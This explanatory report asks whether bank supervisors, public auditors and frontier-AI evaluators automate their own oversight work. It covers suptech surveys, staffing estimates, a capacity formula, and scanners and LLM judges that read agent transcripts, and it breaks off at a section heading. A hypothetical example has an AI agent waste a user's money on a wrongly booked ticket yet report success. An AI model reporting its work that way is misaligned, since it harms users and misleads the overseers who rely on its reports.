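# Whether regulators and AI auditors automate their own oversight work

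## What oversight bodies do and which parts a machine could take over

An oversight body, such as a bank regulator or public auditor, examines other organisations against rules or against the claims they make about themselves. A few government institutes, nonprofits and private firms now do similar work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the systems companies build on them. Much of the job consists of gathering records, running tests and reading the results, and software can do some of this work. Whether oversight bodies let it do so depends both on the software and on staff, money and law.

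### The bodies

Financial supervisors monitor banks, insurers and investment firms continuously. Each firm regularly sends them data, and they can demand more and penalise firms that break the rules. Supreme audit institutions, such as the Government Accountability Office in the United States and the National Audit Office in Britain, are their countries' highest public auditors. They check whether government departments spent money lawfully and got what they paid for, usually after the money has been spent.

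The bodies that examine frontier AI are younger and mostly weaker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studies the risks of advanced AI to inform governments and has no regulatory role. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a division of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI changed its name in autumn 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the remit under the new name, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers (the companies that train frontier models) and run unclassified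 evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. In May 2026 NIST announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). By November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

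The EU AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model, demand information and impose sanctions, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. The office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*.

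Private evaluators work outside government. METR, a nonprofit funded mainly by donations, measures what AI agents can do and investigates incidents together with developers. Other private auditors may work for profit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for a profession of auditors who would use deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims, partly so that society does not have to rely entirely on governments for the necessary expertise. The profession gained some political support that autumn, when AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House and agreed to work with "independent auditors" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

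An oversight body's powers affect what it can automate, because a tool can only process what the body has obtained. A bank supervisor can order a bank to send data in a fixed format every month. CAISI and METR, by contrast, see what developers agree to show them, and developers can narrow or end that access.

### The steps of the work

Oversight bodies differ, but their work follows roughly the same seven steps. Each step includes some tasks that software could do and some decisions that a person still has to make.

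| Step | What software can do | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to examine | Rank firms or models by risk, using data already on file | Whether the ranking reflects the risks that matter this year |
| Collecting evidence | Put returns, logs and documents into one format and flag the gaps | What to demand beyond what the examined party offers |
| Testing | Run thousands of test tasks on a model, or check every payment instead of a sample | What result would count as a failure |
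| Reading | Search the whole record for a stated pattern | Which patterns to look for |
| Judging | Propose a grade against a written criterion and point to the evidence | Whether the evidence proves a breach or a danger |
| Reporting | Draft text and check its figures against the evidence | What to publish, and with how much confidence |
| Following up | Watch for changes that make an old finding out of date | Whether to reopen the case, penalise or let it rest |

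Financial supervisors already use such software, which they call suptech, short for supervisory technology. In a survey of authorities, Jermy Prenio of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, found that their tools are concentrated in data visualisation, regulatory reporting, financial risk assessment and supervisory automation. Most of these uses belong near the top of the table, where the inputs are numbers and the format is fixed.

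For frontier AI, the case for automating later steps of oversight is also strong. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want automated monitoring of the parts that change fast, and findings that lapse automatically once their assumptions stop holding. They leave slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, to periodic deep assessments. They also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive for a developer to hand over. Evaluators have already partly automated testing. METR, for example, maintains Hawk, an open-source platform for running agent evaluations at scale.

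One caveat to the right-hand column is that a language model can technically produce a verdict on whether a firm broke the law. The decision stays with a person because somebody has to answer for it, to a court or to the party under examination, and that accountability only means something if the person actually decides. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, see a clear risk that people who approve an AI system's suggestions will at some point stop exercising independent judgment and rubber-stamp them. They are writing about staff in regulated firms, but an inspector with many machine-drafted findings to sign by a deadline is in much the same position.

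### Transcripts, scanners and LLM judges

Overseeing frontier AI differs most from overseeing a bank's accounts at the reading step, which has its own vocabulary. Suppose a user asks an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out a series of steps with software tools) to book a morning flight to Lisbon for under 200 euros. The agent reports success, and the airline's records show the right flight at the right price. But halfway through, the agent bought a ticket for the wrong day, cancelled it, and lost 180 euros of the user's money.

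This agent gets full marks on a test that checks only the final booking. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, made the same point with a flight-booking example in the Associated Press story that La Nación carried. He said people can miss a huge mistake if they don't look at the entire set of steps. The transcript records those steps. It contains the instructions, the model's messages and reasoning, every call the agent made to a tool (such as a payment page) and what each call returned.

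A scanner is an automated method for searching transcripts for a stated pattern. The simplest kind matches text. In the Lisbon case, it could flag every transcript with more than one payment. Text matching is exact and takes little compute, but it finds only the kinds of problems somebody anticipated. A large language model (LLM) can answer a less precise question, such as "did the agent waste the user's money?", and return a yes or no with the step that justifies it. An LLM used to grade or classify an AI system's output is called an LLM judge. It may catch a wasteful upgrade that no text pattern would have matched, but it may also miss the cancelled ticket or wrongly flag a seat fee that the user wanted. The two terms overlap because a scanner can use an LLM judge to classify transcripts.

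Someone then has to check the flagged transcripts, and the time this takes is the review burden. In a hypothetical example, a person who spends ten minutes on each of 10,000 transcripts needs about 1,670 hours to read them all. If a scanner flags 300 of them, checking those takes 50 hours, and if it flags 3,000, checking them takes 500 hours. Reviewers also need to read some of the unflagged transcripts to learn what the scanner missed, which adds to either figure.

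### Three activities that are easy to confuse

People use "AI in auditing" and "AI in regulation" to mean an overseer automating its own work, a company automating its compliance with the overseer's rules, or an overseer auditing an AI system that somebody else uses. They often cite evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

In finance, technology that authorities use for supervision is called suptech, and technology that regulated institutions use to meet their obligations and manage their own risks is called regtech. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, drew this distinction in *The Use of Supervisory and Regulatory Technology by Authorities and Regulated Institutions* (2020). The FSB hoped suptech would give authorities better surveillance and analysis and real-time indicators of risk. A bank that buys software to fill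 in its regulatory returns has not automated supervision, though the software may give the supervisor cleaner data.

For AI, the corresponding idea on the company's side is automated compliance. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future AI systems to run evaluations of a developer's models, compile its transparency reports, monitor for incidents and send the disclosures to the regulator. They treat automation by regulators separately, but hold that automated compliance works best when regulators responsibly automate as well. One practical reason is that developers who can produce two-hundred-page reports at almost no cost could send regulators more than their staff can read.

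The remaining activity, auditing somebody's AI, doesn't require the auditor to automate anything. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that American courts defer to a government agency's use of AI if the agency has audited its tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. An official could do such an audit with a questionnaire and a spreadsheet. In frontier AI the activities overlap, because an evaluator that uses an LLM judge to read an agent's transcripts is both auditing AI and automating its own work. This counts as automated oversight only because the evaluator is automating its own work.

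Some cases are borderline. In July 2026, engineers at the AI Security Institute described using frontier models to search the institute's own research platform for misconfigurations. The institute is an oversight body and it used AI, but it was examining its own computers rather than a developer's model.

### The argument for expecting automation

There is a natural five-premise argument that oversight bodies will automate, and that those with the least technical skill have the most to gain.

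1. The work exceeds what the staff can do.
2. Machines can do a substantial part of it.
3. A body short of technical skill can obtain the tools and run them.
4. The body can rely on the results.
5. Relying on them leaves the body independent.

Therefore such bodies will automate, and their oversight will scale with the work.

The first two premises are the easiest to believe. Caputo gives a general reason for the second. Earlier technologies produced more records, which scarce human experts then had to process, whereas general-purpose AI may let overseers question large records at much lower marginal cost. He is writing about courts, Congress and the public overseeing the records of government agencies, but his reasoning doesn't depend on that setting. It leaves open how much review would be needed, and review can use up a good part of the saving.

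The third premise both supports and weakens the argument. The less skill a body has, the more it would gain from a machine that supplies skill, but the less able it is to choose that machine, set it up and notice when it fails. The Toronto Centre's *SupTech Leveraging Technology for Better Supervision* notes that supervisors can build tools, buy them or combine the two. Buying gets around the shortage of programmers, but supervisors are still short of people who can tell a good tool from a bad one.

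Premise 4 covers two kinds of error that call for different remedies. A false alarm takes up review time, but a reviewer who checks the flag will usually discover the mistake. A miss creates no immediate work and may never be discovered. How much error an oversight body can tolerate also depends on how it uses the result. A scanner that is accurate enough to decide which transcripts a person reads first may be far too inaccurate to support a fine.

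Premise 5 is a serious concern for evaluators of frontier AI, because the best models for reading transcripts come from the companies whose models produced them. It hardly arises for a bank supervisor that buys software from a firm it does not supervise. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses significant free tokens from them (tokens are the units of text by which developers meter and charge for the use of a model). Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from commercial and political influence and would require disclosure of financial relationships. This raises the question of whether free access to a model counts as a financial relationship, which public auditors of road-building contracts never had to consider.

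Even if all five premises hold, they establish only that a body could automate and would benefit from it, which doesn't prove the conclusion that it will. The body also needs a budget, a legal basis, a manager willing to change how the staff work, and somebody prepared to take the blame when the tool misses something. The public gets most of the benefit of better oversight, while officials bear the trouble of bringing in a new system, so an official can agree with every premise and still postpone the project.

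Financial authorities have been trying to automate oversight the longest, and their experience shows that this gap is real. *Making Suptech Work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025) uses survey data from 112 financial authorities in 97 countries to follow projects from a feasibility trial through a working prototype to a deployed tool in daily use. According to its summary, many authorities are experimenting, but only a few have moved from pilot projects to full use.

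Adoption can also happen without the premises. According to Caputo, American federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI while under executive direction to adopt the technology faster. Few of those uses may involve oversight, but such an order can lead an agency to give inspectors a tool before anyone has checked whether its results are reliable.

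## How far the workload exceeds the staff, and how much automation could save

Whether an oversight body has too much work for its staff depends on how much oversight it is supposed to do, and writers who complain of the gap often don't specify that amount. A popular example is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at American banks and supervises many of the smaller ones. The FDIC's *Consumer Compliance Supervisory Highlights* (2026) reports that the agency supervises about 2,755 state-chartered banks and thrifts and conducted about 825 consumer compliance examinations in 2025. These examinations check whether a bank obeys consumer protection laws, such as the rules on disclosing what a mortgage costs. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* presents the two figures as an imbalance between the agency's mandate and its staff, with most banks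 unexamined in any given year.

The figures are right, but they don't show a staff shortage, because the FDIC doesn't aim to examine a healthy bank every year. Its Consumer Compliance Examination Manual sets the interval by the bank's size and past ratings, and a well-rated bank waits several years. At 825 examinations a year, the average bank gets one about every 3.3 years, which is consistent with such a schedule. The FDIC did a similar number in 2024, about 800, according to Orrick's *FDIC issues its 2025 Consumer Compliance Supervisory report* (2025).

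FDIC staff closed 32,128 written complaints and telephone calls in 2025, 21% more than the year before. They still acknowledged every written complaint within 14 days and answered 98.9% of complaints within their target times. An overwhelmed complaints unit would probably have a backlog, and these figures show no sign of one.

A better argument for a gap is that unexamined banks may have violations no one has found. In 2025 examiners cited 29 of the most severe violations, those that caused significant harm, or about one for every 28 examinations. If they had examined all 2,755 banks and found severe violations at the same rate, they would have cited about 97. That estimate is probably too high, because examiners already visit poorly rated banks more often, and because one examination now covers several years of conduct, so yearly examinations would each find less. Still, a few cases can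 matter a great deal. The FDIC took only 16 formal enforcement actions over consumer compliance that year, but its restitution orders came to about $1.2 billion. Software that helps an agency like the FDIC find a seriously harmful bank a year earlier may therefore be worth more than software that lets it examine every bank.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is a stronger example of workload growing faster than staff. It regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms, and PYMNTS reports that it is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for compliance with money-laundering rules, which would give it 2.7 times as many firms to oversee. About two dozen professional bodies now share that job. Many of the added businesses are presumably small law and accountancy practices that need far less attention than a bank, and the FCA may hire more staff. But there are many failings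 to find, since only 24% of the accountancy firms and 29% of the legal firms assessed in 2024–25 complied fully with the rules. By comparison, 98% of the FDIC's banks had a satisfactory rating or better, though that standard is easier to meet.

### Frontier AI: small staffs and new duties

Frontier AI has no established examination cycle to fall behind on, so the comparison has to be between the staff and the work the law is adding.

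The oversight bodies have small staffs. Assuming each employee costs $250,000 including overheads, CAISI's budget would pay for about 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The EU AI Office's safety unit is about that size, while the British institute can afford several times as many people.

The EU office also has the heaviest new duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers whose models are in the Act's systemic-risk class must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The office's staff have to read the documents this produces, on top of any evaluations the office decides to run itself. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the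 caseload will grow again then.

American states are handing more of the work to private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. Under laws like these, private auditors do most of the testing, but there are very few of them, and the state still needs people who can judge whether an audit was done well.

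A government that audited frontier AI directly would need hundreds of people, according to the best-known estimate. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. For most regimes, it counted the staff at the responsible American regulator who do audit work, divided that number by the industry's revenue, and multiplied the result by $25 billion, its figure for American generative AI revenue in 2024.

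| Audited industry | Audit staff at the regulator | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 36 | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.9 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 11 | 13.6 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | 0.2 | under 30 |
| Company accounts | 2 | about 0 | under 30 |

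The staffing estimate depends almost entirely on which row AI belongs in. Stein and colleagues put it near the top, which implies hundreds of staff, because a few firms dominate the market, the possible harm to outsiders is large and uncertain, and checking a developer's claims is expensive and involves sensitive information. If AI is more like company accounting, the same method gives fewer than 30. That figure is misleading, though, because it counts two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission and leaves out the staff of the separate board that inspects audit firms.

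Revenue is also a poor measure of audit work. If a developer doubles its sales of the same model, the method doubles its estimate of the auditors needed, even though there is nothing new to audit. Some of the inputs are also unreliable. The appendix puts the American market for nuclear plant cybersecurity at $0.36 billion, which with 36 staff gives 100 staff per billion dollars, not 66.7. Correcting that alone would raise the top row to about 2,500. Stein and colleagues call their figures rough first approximations, which seems fair.

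They also tried estimating from the bottom up. They sent a worksheet to people who audit advanced AI or work close to it, and 11 replied, from developers, regulators, universities and nonprofits. The replies produced ranges for the labour needed to audit one model, or one major update, if the risks turn out to be serious. Running standard benchmarks takes one to three people a week. Four other jobs take 10 to 100 people a month each:

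- having experts attack the model to bring out dangerous knowledge;
- building software around the model to draw out what it can and tends to do;
- studying how people interact with it;
- assessing its effects on society.

Together these four come to between 40 and 400 person-months per model. Adding up the ends of several ranges exaggerates the spread, but the totals still give a sense of scale. The EU's safety unit has about 40 people, or 480 person-months a year, so if its staff did nothing else, they could cover twelve models a year at the low end and one at the high end. This comparison is better evidence for the first premise than the FDIC's figures, though it rests on 11 people's guesses in 2024.

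The same worksheet gives some reason to doubt the second premise. Stein and colleagues classed benchmark testing as automated, but it already took little labour. Nearly all the labour was in the adversarial tests and the studies of social impact, which they classed as manual. AI agents have improved a great deal since 2024 and may have reduced that labour, especially in the adversarial tests, which involve more software work, but a study of how people interact with a model still needs people.

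### What a given amount of automation buys

It is easy to overestimate how far automation stretches a staff if the review burden is left out. Suppose a case used to take one unit of staff time. Software now does a share p of the work, and a person checks that share in a fraction r of the time it used to take. The new time per case is

(1 − p) + pr

and the same staff can handle one divided by that many cases. If software does 60% of the work and checking takes a quarter of the old time, p is 0.6 and r is 0.25. Each case then takes 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 of the old time, and the staff can handle about 1.8 times as many. With no checking at all they could handle 2.5 times as many.

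| Share of work automated (p) | No checking (r = 0) | Checking takes a quarter of the old time (r = 0.25) | Checking takes half (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times as many cases | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

In the bottom row, an agency automates 90% of its work. Its capacity rises tenfold if it checks nothing, but less than doubles if checking the output takes half as long as doing the work did. Automating 60% with quicker checks would do at least as well. Past a certain point, the agency gains more by making the output easier to check than by automating another task.

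If Congress wanted the FDIC to examine every bank every year, examinations would rise from 825 to 2,755. With the same staff, the time per examination would have to fall to 30% of its current level. Software would have to do about 70% of the work if nobody checked its output. If r were 0.25, it would have to do about 93%, which leaves very little for interviews, arguments with the bank's lawyers and the final judgement. If checking took more than about 30% of the old time, no amount of automation would be enough, because checking alone would use up the available hours even if everything were automated.

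The FCA would need to automate a bit less. If every firm needed the same attention, it could take on the new firms without hiring by automating about 63% of its work with no checking, or about 84% if checking took a quarter as long as doing the work by hand (r = 0.25). The new firms are probably simpler, so the real share is likely lower.

The formula leaves out the staff time needed to set up the software, maintain it and train colleagues to use it. If that takes a tenth of the staff, the 1.8 in the main example falls to about 1.6. The formula also assumes that an hour saved on drafting letters can be spent examining loans, but in a real agency different people may do those jobs. The value of r varies with how often the software is wrong and how much harm an unnoticed mistake would do.

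But the formula may also understate how much software could help, because it counts cases without accounting for which ones are examined. Suppose 97 of the FDIC's 2,755 banks had one severe violation each. If examiners picked 825 banks at random, they would expect to find 29 of the violations. If software ranked the banks well enough to double the share of bad ones among the 825, examiners would find 58. That is as many as they would expect from doubling the number of random examinations, even if the software saved no time. Supervisors already choose banks partly by risk, so the improvement over current practice would be smaller than over random selection.

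### Which supervisory tasks language models could speed up

One source for realistic values of p is *AI and the Fed*, in which Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson (2025) tried to measure how much of the work at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, language models could speed up. The Fed also supervises banks, and supervision is the largest item in the budgets of its twelve regional Reserve Banks, at 29.5% of expenses. From that share, Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson infer a supervisory staff of about 6,260.

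They describe how AI could help at three stages of a bank examination. During planning, it could combine financial ratios and transaction histories with old reports and examiners' notes, score each bank's vulnerability, and suggest when to examine it and with how many people. While examiners collect evidence, it could search bank documents and meeting minutes for gaps in governance or controls. At the end, it could help draft the letters that tell a bank what to fix, which have to follow templates and keep a consistent tone. Examiners would still interview the bank's auditors and senior managers.

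These are proposals. The measurement comes later and covers the whole workforce. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson matched employment records to a standard American database that lists the tasks in each occupation, which gave them 7,820 tasks in 360 occupations. Then they had a language model judge whether a tool like itself could at least halve the time for each task without making the result worse. The answers were:

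- no for 5,290 tasks, or 68%;
- yes, but only with extra software built around the model, for 1,197 tasks, or 15%;
- yes, with the model alone, for 1,319 tasks, or 17%;
- yes, if the model could also handle images, for the remaining 14.

About a third of the tasks had some potential for automation. The "no" group was so large partly because the model had instructions to answer no whenever a task involved a high degree of human interaction, a final decision or something that a human must legally do, and to default to no when in doubt. These exclusions are sensible for supervision because they roughly match the work an accountable official would have to keep. But they mean that the 68% partly reflects a rule about what machines ought to do, as well as what they can do.

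Examiners should have above-average exposure to AI, since the study puts accountants and auditors in its high-exposure group and lists examiners among the professionals who could benefit substantially. The study estimates how many hours AI could assist for three other functions, but not for supervision. For open-market operations, it multiplies the 2.21 million staff hours by the New York Fed's exposure score of 0.53 to get about 1.17 million hours.

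That step is shaky. A task scores 1 if the model can speed it up alone, 0.5 if it needs extra software, 0.75 if it is one of the image tasks, and 0 otherwise. The average over all 7,820 tasks is about 0.25, but the Reserve Banks score between 0.52 and 0.55. The Banks may employ more people in exposed jobs. However, the paper also describes its occupation scores as scaled so that 1 stands for the most exposed occupation in the sample, and a score on a relative scale isn't a share of anyone's working day.

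Assume, generously, that AI could assist with 53% of work hours. A task counted as a "yes" if AI could cut the time it takes by at least half. With a cut of exactly half (p = 0.53 and r = 0.5 in the formula), each case would take about 74% of the old time, so the same staff could handle 1.36 times as many. The FDIC does similar work, and with the same gain it could complete about 1,120 examinations a year instead of 825. That is roughly what it would get from hiring a third more examiners, but 1,120 is still far below 2,755.

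Better tools could save more time, since "at least half" is only a minimum. Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson cite a test in which a system used language models to update United Nations reports on GDP. It saved 80 to 90% of the time and made fewer errors than people did by hand, though it struggled with charts that lacked clear labels. They also cite a study in which an AI system was more accurate than three quarters of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses overall, apparently because they had trouble combining the predictions with what they already knew. The GDP result is probably a better guide to drafting examination letters than to deciding whether a bank is sound, which is more like reading a scan.

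*AI and the Fed* includes no timings of examiners working with and without the software. In *The New AI Jobs in Supervision*, the newsletter writer mhsu2112 tried to extend the analysis to individual supervisory tasks by asking Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, to rate them. The ratings add detail but don't measure time saved. The field lacks a trial that times some examinations done the old way and others done with the tool, including the time spent checking the tool's output.

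### Whether the tools change how banks behave

Supervisors want banks to report honestly and take fewer foolish risks, and the hours a tool saves don't measure whether it achieves that. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) examines banks' behaviour directly, using data from a suptech application at the Central Bank of Brazil. It tracks what each bank did after a "SupTech event", an occasion when the central bank's use of the application concerned that bank.

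Banks revealed inconsistencies in how they had been reporting their risks, and they tightened credit to less creditworthy firms. Degryse and colleagues interpret the tighter credit as a real reduction in risk-taking. It hurt the weaker firms that borrowed from those banks, but the researchers found that the spillovers were small.

This is stronger evidence than a forecast of tasks exposed to automation, because it covers a tool in actual use and how banks behaved. Most writing about suptech only describes what a tool can do. The first result is particularly relevant to automated oversight because bad data from a supervised firm would make any risk ranking built on it unreliable. A tool that leads banks to reveal errors in their reports therefore improves the data for the next round.

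The study does not settle the staffing question, though. A supervisor who spotted the same problem by hand and raised it with the bank might have had the same effect. In that case, the software would have helped only by finding more such problems, or finding them sooner. The study's explanation supports this possibility, since it attributes the results to moral suasion, which means that a bank changes course because its supervisor presses it to, without a formal penalty.

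Moral suasion works on a bank because the supervisor will return and can take stronger action if the bank doesn't comply. The EU AI Office has been in a comparable position since its enforcement powers began, but CAISI and METR depend on developers' consent. If CAISI and METR automated their testing as well as Brazil automated its bank supervision, they might find just as many problems but still have much less influence over what the developer did next.

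## How many regulators and public auditors use automated tools

The Brazilian application is in daily use, and supervisors there act on what it finds. Surveys of oversight bodies tend to count tools like it together with many that are still experiments, which is one reason their results vary so much. The share of bodies that have adopted some kind of AI ranges from 2% to 87%, depending on the survey and the question.

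"Adoption" can mean that a body is testing a tool, that its staff have a working tool, or that it bases decisions on the tool's output. If any use counts, 35 of 36 OECD member countries have adopted AI in at least one area of government, according to *Adopting and governing AI in government* (OECD, 2026). The report also warns that governments have trouble measuring what AI achieves, which contributes to a growing number of pilots that are unlikely to expand.

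### Financial supervisors

The Cambridge SupTech Lab, a University of Cambridge group that helps financial authorities adopt new technology, surveys these authorities each year. The full 2024 edition, published in September 2025, found that 171 authorities in 107 countries had live suptech (supervisory technology) tools, according to *The SupTech Pulse bi-weekly newsletter*.

Only 139 authorities took part that year, though, so at least 32 of the 171 came from elsewhere. Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2024* pools three years of answers from 228 authorities and also draws on the Lab's online catalogue of suptech products. The total may therefore still include an authority that reported a tool in 2022 and abandoned it in 2023.

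Wellington and Resch (2025), in *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*, report that the 2025 edition counted 197 authorities in 140 countries, up from 54 authorities in 2022. That is 26 more authorities and 33 more countries than in the edition discussed above. So few added authorities can't easily account for that many added countries, so the two editions probably counted countries differently. Some of the growth since 2022 probably also comes from the Lab hearing about more authorities.

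The share of respondents with a live tool is a better measure. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief about authorities in emerging and developing economies, reports a share of 85% in advanced economies and 53% elsewhere. The 2025 survey covered 148 authorities, 120 of them in emerging and developing economies. If the other 28 were in advanced economies, about 87 respondents had a live tool, which is 59% of those surveyed and less than half of the 197.

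A separate survey from the same year, Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation*, similarly found that 21 of 33 supervisory institutions (64%) used suptech. Of those 21, 20 used it to collect and check data, and 17 used it to analyse data. Both surveys may overstate the share, because authorities that use such tools have more reason to answer a questionnaire about them.

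The surveys are less reliable on trends. In 2024 the Lab reported that poorer countries were catching up. The gap between advanced and emerging economies had been 25 percentage points in 2023, and Starling Insights' *The State of SupTech 2024* (2025) puts it at 14 points in 2024. But CGAP's figures for 2025 imply a gap of 32 points. Poorer countries are unlikely to have fallen so far behind in a year. More likely, different authorities answered the survey. Only about 28 respondents were from advanced economies, so each one moves that group's percentage by almost four points. The Lab also narrowed its definition of suptech in 2024, which makes comparisons with earlier years harder.

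### How many of them use AI

Suptech includes a lot of ordinary software, such as portals that reject a bank's return if the columns don't add up. AI is less common. In the Lab's 2024 survey, 60% of authorities were exploring or piloting AI. This includes 33% that were only doing initial research, which may not involve any software, and 27% that had pilot projects, which can include trials and prototypes.

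The 2025 survey has a more detailed breakdown for generative AI, which produces text and other content. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues reported it in a 2026 study for S&P Global, which sells credit ratings and financial data. Of the 148 authorities, 36% said generative AI did not yet apply to their work. The share that counts as using it depends on which of the remaining answers are included.

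| What counts as adopting generative AI | Share of authorities | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring, piloting or using it | 64% | 95 |
| Piloting or using it | 34% | 50 |
| Using it, if only on a limited scale | 18% | 27 |
| Sustained use with continuous improvement | 2% | 3 |

The Lab had reported that the share of authorities using generative AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 19% in 2024. The 2025 figure is 34% with pilots and about 18% without them, so use either nearly doubled or stayed flat, depending on whether the 19% included pilots. CGAP gives 18% for 2025, which suggests that the 19% excluded pilots and that growth stalled, although CGAP's figure may cover only emerging economies.

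Summaries of these surveys can make adoption look even higher. The highlights at the top of CGAP's brief give the 85% and 53% as the shares of authorities that use "AI-powered SupTech". In the body of the brief, the same percentages refer to suptech of any kind, which is much more plausible.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) contains the largest recent survey specifically about AI. Of 130 central banks and other financial regulators, 48% were exploring AI or not engaged with it, 33% were piloting it and 18% were scaling it up. Financial firms were well ahead, with 40% at an advanced stage. Some regulators were piloting or using AI for specific purposes: 31% to watch markets for misconduct, 27% to supervise controls against money laundering and 25% to protect consumers. Those figures include pilots, so the shares with a deployed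 tool for each purpose must be lower.

Some authorities seem to use AI without counting it as adoption. Only 24% of the regulators used no foundation models (the general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products), so about three quarters did use them. But only about half described themselves as piloting AI or further along. If the same authorities answered both questions, at least a quarter of them used a foundation model and still called themselves explorers or not engaged. Presumably their staff use chatbots for tasks like drafting emails, which the authorities don't regard as supervision.

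For AI agents, the difference in definitions has the opposite effect, and this survey gives the higher figure. About 28% of its regulators reported piloting or using agents, which would be around 36 authorities. Fernández and colleagues used survey data and interviews with officials at six supervisory authorities and one international institution, and found only a handful of supervisors building and testing agents for low-risk work. One of the central banks they interviewed had deployed an agent that identifies high-risk categories at supervised firms and suggests next steps to analysts, which cut review time from a week to less than a day. In the survey, though, a respondent could easily apply the fashionable word "agent" to a chatbot that searches the rulebook.

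There is less evidence that regulators in poorer countries use AI for core supervision. CGAP cites a World Bank survey of 27 authorities in emerging and developing economies, 17 of them in Africa. Most said AI was a priority for their boards, but none of the African authorities used AI-powered tools for core supervisory work.

### A prototype and a catalogue of tools

Wellington and Resch describe a complaints reader that shows how much work an authority can do on a tool before anyone uses it. Central banks get thousands of complaints from the public each year, which could tell them which banks mistreat customers. Many arrive as handwritten letters or scans, sometimes in more than one language, so staff can't easily search or count them. A central bank in the Middle East worked with Abhi, a financial technology company from Pakistan, on software that handles complaints in these steps:

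1. It takes in a complaint in Arabic or English, as a PDF, a scanned image or a handwritten page.
2. It extracts the text.
3. It identifies the main themes of the complaint.
4. It turns the complaint into a structured record, which takes seconds.
5. It writes a short summary in both languages for the supervisor.

Abhi had built a proof of concept, and the central bank was still considering whether to put it into operation. The bank also wanted to match complaints to preset responses by urgency. In a survey this project would probably count as a pilot, although no supervisor had yet used it to handle a complaint in daily work. Some authorities are at a much earlier stage. The Financial Regulatory Commission of Mongolia still ran core tasks on Excel spreadsheets when an outside company reviewed its work and drew up a plan for new tools.

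AI looks more established when one counts tools than when one counts authorities. Fernández and colleagues examined a catalogue of 390 suptech products and found that 304 involved AI. Of those, 61% (about 185) were deployed and 39% were prototypes or proofs of concept. Among products without AI, 76% were in production. AI tools are more likely to be unfinished, as one would expect of newer technology, but 185 deployed tools is still a lot.

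The catalogue is biased towards successful tools, though, because people have little reason to list one that failed. The catalogue's owner, Digital Transformation Solutions, also co-published the 2025 survey and contributed to the S&P Global study. Some of the examples Fernández and colleagues pick out aren't supervision in the usual sense. The central banks of Portugal and Mozambique use AI assistants to answer the public's questions about banking products, and another project forecasts inflation.

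CONSOB, Italy's securities regulator, worked with the University of Trento on software that searches green bond disclosures for misleading sustainability claims. The software cut the time for an analysis from four hours to ten minutes. Fernández and colleagues don't separate out the time staff spend checking the result, so the real saving may be much smaller.

Authorities rarely have better numbers. In the Lab's 2024 survey, 82% of respondents said suptech had improved their ability to detect and reduce risks, and 80% said it helped them make decisions and save time. But 63% of the regulators in the 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found the value of AI difficult to measure. The surveys asked about different things, since most suptech isn't AI, and a supervisor can reasonably feel that a tool helps without knowing how much. Still, many of the favourable answers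 are probably impressions, often from people whose organisation chose and paid for the tool.

### Why authorities adopt tools, and what they say stops them

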